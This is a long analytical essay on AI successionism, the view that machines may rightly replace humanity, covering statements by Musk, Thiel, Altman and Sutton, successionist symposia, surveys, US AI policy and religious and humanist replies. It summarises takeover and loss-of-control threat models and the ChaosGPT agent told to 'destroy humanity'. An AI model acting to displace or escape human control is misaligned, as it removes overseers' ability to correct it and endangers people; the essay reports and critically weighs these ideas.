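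In February Musk told Patel that it would be good for intelligence to spread into the future, "ideally" including human intelligence. Patel asked whether the purpose of going to Mars was then for AIs to carry on if something happened to the humans. Musk said, "Yeah," but added that he was "very pro-human" and wanted humans to be "along for the ride". thezvi concluded that Musk doesn't seem very concerned about whether humans survive, so long as the AIs are conscious and intelligent. That is a little harsh, but "ideally" is a weak commitment to human survival. In 2012 Musk had wanted a colony on Mars to preserve human consciousness, whereas by 2026 machines without any people would apparently achieve at least part of what he wanted.

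Musk was more definite on 1 December 2026, when Liel Leibovitz, who hosts a podcast for the Jewish magazine *Tablet*, asked him whether it was a tragedy or a law of nature if humans were only a bootloader. In Huxiu's translation, Musk replied that digital intelligence will exceed biological intelligence by a factor of millions or more, but that he doesn't think humans should leave the stage because of it. Gândul (2026), a Romanian news site, quotes him as wanting a future in which both humanity and AI develop. According to Vedomosti's *Культ ИИ и повсеместная симуляция* (2026), he also said that the chance of a superintelligence destroying all or most of humanity was "not zero". This is consistent with 10 to 20 per cent, although it sounds much smaller.

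Musk again argued for keeping humans as a kind of backstop, since nobody knows yet how robust digital intelligence is. Freedom Bunker's *Elon Musk Makes Unsettling Prediction About The Future Of God* (2026) reports this as him suggesting that humans could be a safeguard against a hostile superintelligence. That is hard to reconcile with his forecast, since chimpanzees are no safeguard against us. Humans make more sense as a backup in case the machines break down, though the machines, like Butler's, would need us only until they could keep themselves running.

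Musk called himself pro-human in a February interview, before the post that drew criticism, though he may have softened his views in a December interview, after two months of that criticism. In both interviews he named the Culture novels of the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks as his model of a good future. In those books, superintelligent machines make nearly all the important decisions and look after humans, who live long and pleasant lives. So Musk accepts that machines will take control and welcomes their spread, but wants people to be there too. He comes close to holding successionism if it is a view about who should run the future, but he doesn't hold it if it means gladly accepting human extinction.

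His interest in the merge seems to have faded. In December he mentioned brain implants as a way to feed a simulated world into a person's senses. He also said that humans would still be needed as a last safety measure even if technology made them much cleverer, a far smaller role than the one he imagined for Neuralink's customers in 2018.

Some people who fear AI much more than Musk does hope for a similar ending. In an open letter to the psychologist Steven Pinker in October 2026, Scott Alexander wrote that banning smarter-than-human AI forever would mean "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". He prefers Plan A, a proposal he helped write, which would first give scientists time to work out how to make such an AI safe. Torres says the plan ends with people willingly handing all power to virtuous superintelligences. Torres counts Alexander as a pro-extinctionist, but handing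 over power is not the same as dying out. Plan A means that people who spend their careers warning about AI may object less to losing control itself than to losing it too early or to the wrong machines.

### Thiel's hesitation and Altman's tools

On his podcast in June 2025, the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked Peter Thiel whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel started to answer, stopped, and said he didn't know. Douthat remarked that this was a long hesitation, and Thiel said the question had many others implicit in it. Douthat then asked whether the human race should survive, and Thiel said yes.

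People shared the exchange widely as evidence that a powerful investor in AI was indifferent to human extinction. Thiel's next remarks suggest a more ordinary reason for his hesitation. He wanted to solve human problems radically, and described the transhumanist ideal as turning our natural bodies into immortal ones. He complained that changing a person's sex was too small a change, because he wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies. If everybody did that, it would be hard to say whether the human race had endured, so somebody who hopes for it might well hesitate over Douthat's question. Thiel's transhumanism is closer to the merge than to successionism, though immortal bodies needn't contain any AI.

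On 1 May 2026 Altman said that OpenAI wants to build tools for people, "not entities to replace them". This sounds like a rejection of all three claims, but The Nation takes it as an attempt to calm people worried about layoffs. In 2025 he had written that "the singularity happens bit by bit, and the merge happens slowly". He is also still pursuing the merge as a business through Merge Labs, a company he co-founded to connect brains to computers. OpenAI invested in the company in January 2026, and it raised about $250 million.

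Altman can consistently believe in both tools and the merge, because a brain implant is a tool that augments its user, at least while the user's own brain does a fair share of the thinking. His May statement is harder to reconcile with his 2017 argument that machines smarter than us would want to be dominant. If he still believes that, OpenAI can't promise to build only tools, because the company's intentions won't determine whether a very smart machine remains a tool. The May statement describes his intentions, and we can't tell from it whether his forecast has changed.

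### Two symposia

Open successionists are easier to find among researchers. In 2025 Richard Sutton talked to David A. Price for a *Wall Street Journal* essay about people Price called "cheerful apocalyptics". Landymore summarises the essay in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*. Sutton compared people who want to control AI with parents who want a button to turn off a child that does the wrong thing. He also said that if humans really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, "I think it would be OK" for them to go. This is a conditional form of successionism. Landymore's headline doesn't fit it, since Sutton was talking to a national newspaper and said he would find the outcome acceptable, not that he hoped for it.

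Daniel Faggella has held two events, called Worthy Successor, for people interested in these ideas. The first took place in 2025 in a $30 million mansion in San Francisco. About 100 AI researchers, philosophers and technologists attended, according to a press report whose opening is reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society. Faggella had told the reporter beforehand that the event was about a "posthuman transition" rather than an AI that forever serves humanity as a tool.

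The second took place that September at the New York Academy of Sciences. Sigal Samuel attended for Vox, on the condition that she name only the keynote speakers. She writes that the audience included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that influence the US government's AI policy. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told them he wanted AI to remain a tool that helps humans flourish. Faggella called him brave and said this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. The audience applauded loudly when Faggella described humanity as a torch that carries the flame of consciousness but might not be its best carrier.

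Over drinks afterwards, Samuel found that the guests disagreed. Some were transhumanists who wanted some version of humanity to continue. A biologist wanted people to merge with AI, and thought that AI should design the merger and then control its own evolution. He added that only a select group of humans would make it through. For everyone else, his proposal might be no better than replacement.

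A researcher from a major AI company went further. He told Samuel that it would be fine if no humans survived, because companies had trained AIs on human writing and so the human spirit would live on. "So on the cosmic level," he said, "I'm okay with it." This is full successionism, but his reason for it is weak. Libraries also preserve human writing, and nobody would say that humanity had survived if only libraries were left.

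Samuel concludes that successionism isn't a fringe view and is becoming highly influential. The symposia are evidence that some people at important companies hold it, but they don't establish how common it is there. Attending didn't imply agreement, since Carson came to argue against the view and Samuel came to report on it. If, hypothetically, 30 guests at the two events worked for companies with 10,000 technical staff between them, they would be 0.3 per cent of that staff. Some of the 30 may have been merely curious, and hundreds of successionists at those companies may not have attended.

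### How many people?

Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer and well-known critic of Silicon Valley, told Price that many AI researchers complain that people are too attached to their own species. He thought few of them believed humans should get out of the way, but said those few are "positioned in stations of great influence". His judgement that they are few is fairly credible, because a critic of the industry has some reason to exaggerate their number. His claim about their influence is harder to check because he doesn't name them. Page would have been one, if Musk's account of him is right. Musk, Thiel and Altman have all said that they want people to survive in some form.

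Some people also claim that 5 to 10 per cent of AI developers hold this view. The figure means little unless we know who was asked and how the question was worded. Some researchers might say they would accept a world in which humans died out but wise and happy machines flourished, though many of them would say no if asked whether AI should replace humanity. A careless survey could even count Yudkowsky as a successionist because of what he would sacrifice in an extreme hypothetical.

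In the best-known survey of AI researchers, conducted in late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 of them how likely various long-term outcomes of advanced AI were, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median researcher gave a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome, for which the questionnaire gave human extinction as an example. The survey did not ask whether researchers held the successionist view, and a successionist who welcomed human extinction would have had trouble deciding whether to rate it as good or bad.

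Researchers can also look for successionists by studying how experts argue. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract 1,943 conclusions about AI risk from Lex Fridman's podcast, on which he interviews scientists and technology executives. The models then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments to find the basic points on which each pair of speakers disagreed. On existential risk, about 40 per cent of these points were about what causes what, 26 per cent were about forecasts, and only 11 per cent were about what is good or bad. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks people overstate the risk and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks nobody can control superintelligence for ever, but both regard human extinction as unacceptable.

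If many of Fridman's guests had welcomed extinction, their values would probably have clashed with the pessimists' more often. The study doesn't count successionists, but it is some evidence that open ones are rare among the guests. It is weaker evidence about what the guests privately believe. They left more than 40 per cent of their value judgements unstated, and language models filled these in on the assumption that each argument was meant to be coherent. If a guest didn't say whether extinction was bad, a model would probably have filled in that he thought it was. The researcher who told Samuel he was fine with extinction might also have been more careful on a popular podcast.

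Most of the public probably rejects this view. Torres writes that virtually none of the roughly 8.3 billion people on Earth want digital beings to take over, but cites no poll. A 2019 study by the psychologist Stefan Schubert and colleagues offers some support. The roughly 2,500 people they questioned in Britain and the United States generally thought that human extinction needed to be prevented. However, the study was about catastrophes, and people might be less opposed to a peaceful handover to happy machines. About half the people in de Garis's audiences were willing to risk building artilects, so the level of opposition may depend a good deal on the audience and how the speaker describes the machines.

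## Effects on AI policy and public debate since 2023

A view that few people hold can still affect policy if those few advise governments, pay for election campaigns or supply the terms that others use in the debate. The journalist Jasmine Sun, who interviews AI researchers off the record, thinks their private beliefs matter because hardly anyone else knows how to build the most advanced systems. But a belief may not change what an influential person does, so showing that it affected policy requires identifying a decision that would probably have gone differently without it.

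### Doomers and accelerationists

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a charity that Max Tegmark co-founded, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no major laboratory stopped. In the arguments that followed, people who wanted to slow AI development were called "doomers" and their opponents "accelerationists". Commentators applied the same labels to the two sides of OpenAI's board crisis that November.

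Many people don't fit the labels used in this debate. Elon Musk signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems about two weeks after registering his own AI company in Nevada. Timnit Gebru and three colleagues also wanted regulation, but criticised the letter for focusing on imaginary future minds while companies were exploiting workers and taking people's data.

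*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts experts by what they expect from AI, not by how fast they want it to develop. Supporters of the dominance doctrine think that whoever first builds superintelligence will gain overwhelming power over everyone else. Supporters of the extinction doctrine think that nobody will be able to control it, so humanity will die out or lose power for good. The replacement doctrine concerns the replacement of workers, not of humanity, and its supporters expect AI to take over much of people's work without overturning the world order.

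Two accelerationists may both oppose a pause but disagree about almost everything else. A believer in dominance may race to build superintelligence because he thinks it will be more dangerous than a nuclear arsenal, while someone who expects AI to be only better software may see little to fear. Successionists don't fit any of the three doctrines. They agree with many doomers that machines will take over, but they don't think that is bad.

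The idea of machine successors comes up in public debate, usually in a mild form. In their study of Lex Fridman's podcast, Koçak and colleagues identified a dispute over whether advanced AI is humanity's protector or its successor. They found six arguments, from five speakers, that superintelligence would help save humanity from dangers such as nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. They found four more, from four speakers, that machines could carry life and humanity's legacy beyond Earth, a prospect people can welcome without wanting machines to replace anyone on Earth.

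Sun says "doomer" is now the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley. She told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi in June 2026 that people use it for a pessimist who would have prevented the Industrial Revolution and kept everyone on the farm. Status goes instead to start-ups such as Mechanize, which promises to automate all human labour, and Cluely, whose slogan was "Cheat on everything". Sun thinks this puts impressionable young people off careers in AI safety, though technical safety research has suffered less, partly because eminent scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton have warned of the dangers. She says the insult has also been extremely effective in Washington.

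This is one well-placed observer's account, and nobody seems to have counted the careers. The insult is also a poor argument, since the Industrial Revolution continued after the British parliament banned children under nine from working in most textile mills in 1833. Still, contempt for caution reached the top of the US government. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". But he also promised in that speech that AI would make workers more productive, so he was not arguing that machines should succeed humans.

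Sun has also met influential people with views she calls "successionist-lite". One complained that everyone at a conference was worried about what would happen to humans, while he was more worried that "the monkeys" (humans) would still be in charge. Another said he was much more interested in what AIs will do with each other in a thousand years than in what happens to humans next year. Sun doesn't think most people in AI companies share these views, but she argues that safety policy is hard to advance when people can't agree that humans should stay in control. That may be true in a working group of experts, but people can support the same rule for different reasons. For example, someone who hopes a wise AI will succeed humanity still has good reason to fear careless development.

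### Somebody will build it anyway

Opponents of AI regulation often argue that if one company or country holds back, another will build the same machine. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes technological determinism, the idea that technological change is inevitable, from productivism, the idea that it is always good. Musk is a determinist but not a productivist, because he thinks nobody can stop AI and fears that it may kill everyone.

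The argument is a sound objection to a rule that stops only careful developers when careless ones are close behind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the most careful company has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster if it builds superintelligence first, and its nearest rival has a 10 per cent chance. A rule that stopped only the careful company would double the risk. But a rule that made both companies spend a year on testing might cut the risk to 3 per cent for one and 6 per cent for the other, so it would be worth having even though someone would still build superintelligence.

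How close the machine is to inevitable depends partly on how many groups could build it. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, point out that when many groups have access to a dangerous technology, the least cautious may decide the outcome for everyone. If *n* groups could build the machine, and each independently has a probability *p* of going ahead, the probability that at least one does so is:

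1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

- With ten groups and a 20 per cent chance for each, it is 89 per cent.
- With three groups and the same 20 per cent chance, it is 49 per cent.
- With ten groups and a 5 per cent chance for each, it is 40 per cent.

If many groups are able to build machine intelligence, it is almost inevitable that one will, even if each group will probably refrain. But governments can change both the number of capable groups and the chance that each one goes ahead. Controls on advanced chips reduce how many groups could build it, and liability for damage makes each less willing to try. Groups also don't decide independently. A company that expects its rivals to go ahead is more likely to do so itself, so the belief that nobody can stop AI makes AI harder to stop. An agreement that everyone trusts makes each company less likely to go ahead.

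Such an agreement would depend on people being able to catch cheats. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and they kept to it because other countries could easily detect an explosion. In 1972 they also agreed to ban biological weapons, but without inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme. Cheating on an AI agreement would be harder to detect than a nuclear test but easier to detect than a biological weapons programme. The largest data centres are hard to hide, and only a few factories make the best chips. But anyone who steals a finished model can copy it, and better programming steadily reduces the number of chips needed to train a comparable one. The inevitability argument is therefore stronger for the next twenty years than for the next five.

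### Successionism as a risk

The same formula explains why some safety researchers worry about an ideology that few people hold. If 1,000 people could each release a dangerous AI, and each had a one in 1,000 chance of wanting to in a given year, the chance that at least one of them would want to that year is 63 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of ChaosGPT. A month after OpenAI released GPT-4, somebody used it to build an autonomous program and told the program to "destroy humanity". It looked up nuclear weapons and posted some tweets, which did no harm, but a more capable system might have caused some.

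Hendrycks and colleagues name accelerationism as one belief that could lead people to release AIs or let AIs displace humanity. They quote Page, Sutton and Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, who wrote that humans "will not remain the crown of creation" and found grandeur in being a tiny part of a universe growing more complex. They call the sentiment "alarmingly common" among leading researchers and technologists, but three quotations don't show how common it is. They also treat wanting to speed up AI and wanting machines to succeed humanity as one ideology. Schmidhuber's remark is a forecast that offers some consolation, and someone could agree with it and still keep every dangerous system contained.

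"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" (2023) sorts the causes of an AI catastrophe into malicious use, competition, accidents inside organisations, and machines that escape control. Successionism is a small part of this account and comes under malicious use. The other three causes could destroy humanity even if everybody who worked on AI wanted humanity to survive.

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them, so people can lose control without any machine seizing it. They describe "AI successionists" as gaining momentum, and warn of an ideology in which humanity leaves the setting of goals to AIs. By their definition, a town that asks an AI to plan bus routes that get everyone to work by nine is still in control, but it would lose control if it asked the AI what the town should want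 and agreed in advance to accept the answer.

A successionist could reply that handing control to machines is itself a goal that people may freely choose and achieve. But Chin and colleagues also require that people remain able to change their goals. A voluntary handover could therefore still count as losing control, just as a person who freely sells himself into slavery loses the ability to make further free choices. Their argument doesn't prove that humanity should keep control.

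These papers show that successionism worries safety researchers, but not that it has affected what companies build. O'Neill and colleagues assert that accelerationism is influencing AI development, and support this by describing how popular it has become in Silicon Valley. Most of their paper is about a different cause, an economy that rewards growth whatever anyone believes.

### Investors, candidates and officials

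In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. In its final form it would have required developers to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut down the models they controlled. The state could have sued them if a model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm all opposed it. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

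The bill's opponents said it would hurt start-ups and discourage companies from publishing their models for anyone to use. Newsom objected that it singled out models by size and cost instead of by how people used them. None of these arguments required a belief in machine successors to humanity. Musk, who had repeatedly called humanity a bootloader, supported the bill.

In August 2025, investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates). Its donors gave $125 million, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million, and Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $12.5 million each in 2025, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*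 (HR NEWS, 2026).

Public First, a rival network that wants stricter regulation, got much of its money from Anthropic. One of its founders is Brad Carson, who had told Faggella's guests in New York that AI should remain a tool. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives the results of the November 2026 elections:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
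| Spent | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Spent on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Leading the Future seems to have done much better, but it backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won without it. Most of its candidates in competitive races lost, according to a WIRED analysis cited in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. Its best-known success was the defeat of Bores, who wrote New York's AI law and ran for a seat in Manhattan. But Public First spent almost twice as much to help him, so the advertisements against him can't fully explain his loss. Wiener won a seat in Congress with Public First's help.

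The super PAC's money may work better as a threat. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, says the aim was to frighten lawmakers away from AI safety. If that worked, the result would be bills that were never introduced, which are hard to count. It didn't work on Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect. The super PAC spent over $2 million on advertisements supporting him, but he came out in favour of the state AI rules that its donors oppose. The donors don't need to win over everyone, though, because AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate and a determined minority can block it, as the super PAC's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out.

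None of this shows that the donors were spending to advance an ideology. Zac Moffatt, who helps run the network, told Fox News that it supports candidates who see the need for a "national regulatory framework" (*AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*). Any company facing fifty sets of state rules would prefer one light federal set, whatever its views on the singularity. The views in Andreessen's manifesto and his investments both gave him reason to donate, so we can't tell from the donation which motivated him. Brockman dropped a second gift of $25 million after OpenAI's employees protested, which suggests that many people who build AI don't want their company's president paying to keep it unregulated.

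Several officials also come from the circles where these ideas are common. Vance worked for one of Thiel's investment firms, and Thiel gave $15 million to support his Senate campaign. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, was once Thiel's chief of staff, and Sriram Krishnan, an adviser on AI, had been a partner at Andreessen's firm. GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* lists the venture capitalist David Sacks, who had worked with Thiel at PayPal, as a co-author of the government's main AI strategy. Dean Ball, whose newsletter Hyperdimensional has discussed the merge, helped to draft it. If such officials brought posthuman ideas into American policy, the strategy is a likely place to find them.

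### The reasons governments give

Three days after taking office in January 2025, President Trump signed an order that revoked or put under review the previous administration's AI rules. Its stated aim, as printed in the Federal Register under the title *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), was American dominance in AI, "in order to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security". The title closely resembles that of an order he signed in February 2019, "Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". Effective accelerationism emerged more than three years after that earlier order, so the movement can't have given him the idea.

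The White House's strategy, *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), followed in July. In it, Trump wrote that global competitors were racing to exploit AI and that the United States had to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, also describes a policy centred on the race with China. The plan's most enthusiastic passage promises "an industrial revolution, an information revolution, and a renaissance—all at once", but the beneficiaries are American workers, scientists and companies. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* finds that the plan deals mostly with near-term actions and reflects many of the recommendations in more than 10,000 public comments.

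The plan also recommended keeping federal AI money away from states with "burdensome" AI regulations. The extract in ETO AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) ties the plan's review of federal rules to an earlier deregulation order that applied to every industry. Trump also wanted fewer rules for oil wells and banks, so his wish to deregulate AI doesn't show that he wants machines to replace humanity.

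Later White House orders are similar. In *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), Trump set up a programme to speed up science with AI and compared its urgency to the Manhattan Project's. In *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2026), he again refused to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation", but took a modest step towards caution by adding that advanced AI raises new national security concerns which agencies must handle together.

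The order of 29 September 2026 is weaker evidence of posthuman influence than it looks. It tells federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", but changes little more than the word. In the full text, published in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, Trump praises the technology because it will "amplify human ingenuity". He defines Super Intelligence as whatever the law already calls artificial intelligence: a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". This definition includes a program that recommends films but might exclude a machine that chose its own goals.

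Trump explained his order to replace "AI" with "super intelligence" by saying "it's not artificial. It's very powerful", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. He also hoped to improve AI's reputation at a time when 71 per cent of Americans in one poll wanted stricter guardrails, Hindustan Times reports. Musk announced that his companies would adopt the new term too, according to Comic Sands (2026). The change may make it harder for officials to warn people about superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, since the same term would also cover every chatbot.

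Politicians rarely make their most unusual reasons public, so some people in the White House may have hoped for a posthuman future even though posthuman language is absent. The government's actions are better evidence, so the table compares three of its decisions with what one would expect if the main motive had been profit, rivalry with China or successionism.

| Policy | Profit | Rivalry | Successionism | What the government did |
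|---|---|---|---|---|
| State AI rules | Replace them with light federal ones | Remove those that slow American firms | Remove those that keep machines under human control | Recommended withholding AI money from states with burdensome rules |
| Research on controlling AI | Fund it if customers want reliable products | Fund it, because armies need weapons that obey | Leave machines free to choose their own goals | Recommended more of it in the Action Plan |
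| Advanced chips for China | Sell them | Withhold them | Sell them, because any country's successor will do | Allowed some sales in December 2025 for a quarter of the revenue |

All three motives would lead a government to attack state rules, so the attack doesn't show which one was behind it. The research on control is evidence against successionism. The chip sales are evidence against rivalry as the only motive, and the government's share of the revenue suggests that money mattered. A milder ideology, the belief that faster technology makes everyone richer, would have led to much the same decisions as profit. Andreessen's ideas may therefore have had some effect on policy, but we can't distinguish that effect from the effect of his industry's interests by looking at these decisions. It is unlikely, given the same decisions, that the wish for a machine successor had much influence on American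 policy.

### Calls to slow down

In 2026, leaders of AI companies supported calls for a slower pace, which suggests that accelerationism does not govern those companies. The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July, and Dario Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that the companies coordinate their pace, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed unilaterally to the first of these. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Musk posted, "Dario is right".

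Amodei's promise and Altman's are better evidence than Musk's post, because a company that admits outside evaluators gives up some secrecy and perhaps some time, and posting requires no such sacrifice. None of the three offered to stop. They could also have commercial reasons for wanting a slower race, since a leading company gains if all the competitors agree to keep roughly their present positions. But people who thought regulators and safety campaigners were holding back the universe would not ask for more supervision.

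Musk's endorsement is weaker evidence about successionism. He posted about success for a bootloader only three weeks later. The two posts are compatible, because anyone who thinks humanity gets only one chance to start its successor has a strong reason to start it carefully. A patient successionist can therefore accept a slower pace, even though it is a defeat for accelerationists.

Accelerationists have had even less success with the public. Two-thirds of voters in an NBC exit poll quoted by NDTV Profit said AI would do society more harm than good, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centres. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes Democrats in several states who won by campaigning against the industry. Many of those voters were thinking about electricity bills and jobs, not about whether machines will succeed humanity. But Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia,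 who won easily, also used the industry's talk about the end of humanity as a reason to vote against the industry. He told his supporters that "tech titans build bunkers" while warning that their own invention might cause human extinction.

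## Religious and humanist opposition in 2025 and 2026

Some opponents of the AI industry object to the very idea of replacing or redesigning humanity. They want to say what is worth keeping about humanity, but they disagree about what that is and about how far people may use technology to change themselves.

### Pope Leo XIV on human limits

Pope Leo XIV wrote his first encyclical, a formal letter on Catholic teaching, about AI. He signed *Magnifica Humanitas* on 15 May 2026, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). Leo XIII had issued *Rerum Novarum*, about workers in the industrial age, exactly 135 years earlier. Popes usually leave presenting encyclicals to cardinals, but Leo XIV presented this one himself on 25 May, with guests including Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic (Wikipedia, *Magnifica Humanitas*).

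Paragraphs 115 to 118 deal with transhumanism and posthumanism, and the National Catholic Register's *‘Magnifica Humanitas’* considers them central to the letter. Leo compares the two movements to an "archipelago of conceptual islands" because each name covers many ideas. He warns that at their extremes they may dehumanise people by treating the human condition as an obstacle. In paragraph 172 he describes a "post-humanist mentality" that regards a person as "an object to be manipulated or a resource to be optimized". Somebody could have that attitude without expecting machines to take over, so his criticism covers much more than successionism.

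Leo defends human limits mainly for the sake of equality. People differ greatly in strength, health and intelligence, so treating weakness as a defect to get rid of makes some people look inferior. Leo fears that others will then justify "necessary sacrifices" from the most vulnerable to improve the species. He holds that human dignity is unconditional, so it doesn't depend on ability or health. He thinks people should go beyond themselves through "fulfillment in love", not out of contempt for their limits. For example, a man who nurses his dying wife goes beyond himself in this sense without making either of them stronger.

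Efforts to remove a weakness can involve contempt for the weak, as eugenics did, though they need not. Opticians correct short sight without despising the short-sighted. An atheist can share the worry about contempt, as Leo may have intended. The Register's commentator points out that John Paul II began with Christ, whereas Leo begins with humanity, since people who have lost their sense of human grandeur won't see why God would become human.

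Leo asks people to "disarm" AI. The National Catholic Bioethics Center's *Bioethical Insights in Magnifica Humanitas* quotes a passage in which he explains that he wants them to stop it from dominating humanity, free it from monopolies and open it to public debate, not to reject it. He also writes that using AI is never purely a technical matter, because it affects people's rights, opportunities and freedom. An engineer whose program screens job applicants should therefore care about more than how accurately it predicts their performance.

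Breaking up monopolies could make AI harder to control. If a company publishes its best model, it gives up its monopoly on that model, but then no one controls it. Governments could instead supervise a few large developers, but those developers would still control the technology. Engels, in *Magnifica Humanitas*, calls the letter brave and necessary, but complains that the Church shies away from the most important question.

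### Transhumanists and posthumanists reply

A Christian transhumanist reply, *On the Magnificence of Humanity*, accepts most of Leo's warnings and describes AI development as increasingly reckless. But it argues that a humanism dating from the Renaissance may lack the intellectual tools for a digital age, and that Christian transhumanists can use technology to become "more than human" if they do so in faith, hope and love.

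The writer doesn't explain which tools are missing. A reader asks why Christian transhumanists don't say "more fully human", since "more than human" suggests that what God created wasn't enough. Leo already agrees if "more than human" only means more loving, but if it means a faster brain or living for centuries, the writer still has to show what these have to do with love.

A secular transhumanist could make a stronger objection to Leo, using a test that Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed in 2006. Anyone who thinks it would be bad to increase some human capacity should say whether it would be good to reduce it and, if not, explain why the present amount is the best. Average life expectancy has risen from about 30 to about 75 over the past 250 years, and hardly anyone thinks the shorter lives were better. It would be a strange coincidence if 75 were exactly right and 150 too long.

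The test works well against people who think limits are good in themselves, but it doesn't refute Leo's main claim, that a person's worth doesn't depend on how many limits they have overcome. He could grant that longer lives would be pleasant and still object to anyone who looked down on people who couldn't have them.

Academic posthumanists have a different complaint. They use "posthumanism" to mean a criticism of ranking some humans above others and humans above everything else. The Global Posthuman Network's *Open Request for Dialogue with Pope Leo XIV on Posthumanism* asks for a meeting with him about paragraph 172, where he attributes to some posthumanist currents the idea of "second-class" humans who serve an elite. They say they have argued the opposite for decades. They are probably right about their own work, but Leo's description fits Bernal, who imagined scientists transforming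 themselves and keeping everyone else docile.

The posthumanists also say that everything has equal dignity. If that includes machines, humans have no special claim to the future, but machines have no right to take it from them.

### What "superhuman" leaves out

The philosopher Shannon Vallor, who works on the ethics of AI at the University of Edinburgh, objects to the word "superhuman" because she thinks it hides what we care about in being human. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (Vallor, 2024), she recalls a conference in September 2023 where Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, used the word. She asked him how a machine without empathy, moral intelligence or conscious self-reflection could become superhuman just by solving problems faster.

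OpenAI's charter illustrates her worry. Since 2018 it has defined AGI as systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work". That measure includes a nurse's shift but excludes sitting up all night with a sick friend, which is unpaid. People who get used to judging machines this way may start to judge themselves the same way, and conclude that a machine with a higher score is a better sort of person.

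Bengio could reply that "superhuman" only means better than any human at some task. A crane has superhuman strength, and nobody feels belittled by it. A machine could also seize control of a power grid without feeling anything, so his warnings don't depend on its having a mind like ours. Using the word hasn't made him sympathetic to successionists either. In Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), he calls what Page and Sutton want "playing dice with humanity's future". He would make it a crime to try to build AI systems that could overpower us and are designed to have their own self-interest.

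Vallor agrees with Bengio that people urgently need to govern AI better. Her argument is more useful against people who treat performance as a measure of worth. A grandmother who can no longer contribute to the economy still has a right to exist, contrary to Moravec's view that we should bow out once we can no longer contribute.

Her argument is weaker where it depends on machines having no experiences. She calls an AI tool "dark inside", which may well be true of today's systems, but nobody has a reliable way to check. If later machines did have feelings, she would need another reason to keep the future human.

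### Value to whom?

Sigal Samuel offers one in her Vox essay on the New York symposium. She writes that no value comes from a cosmic vantage point, because "it's always value to someone", and humans are valuable to humans. This is close to Williams's defence of partiality, and it is a good answer to anyone who asks us to give way to a more valuable species. But if machines became conscious, their lives would be valuable to them too, and Samuel's principle doesn't explain how we should share a planet with them.

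She is also dissatisfied with most "pro-human" replies, which pick out fixed traits that make humans special, then recommend using technology to cure disease but not to augment the species. She quotes Leo's call "to remain profoundly human" as an example. She objects that humans have always changed, as when farming altered the shape of our jaws, and that algorithms are now changing how we pay attention. Vallor tells her that the old formulation is "the naive version of humanism".

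This criticism is a little unfair to Leo, whose idea of dignity doesn't depend on anatomy, but it does expose a gap in his position. If people keep their dignity however much they change, they can't decide which changes to refuse on the basis of dignity alone.

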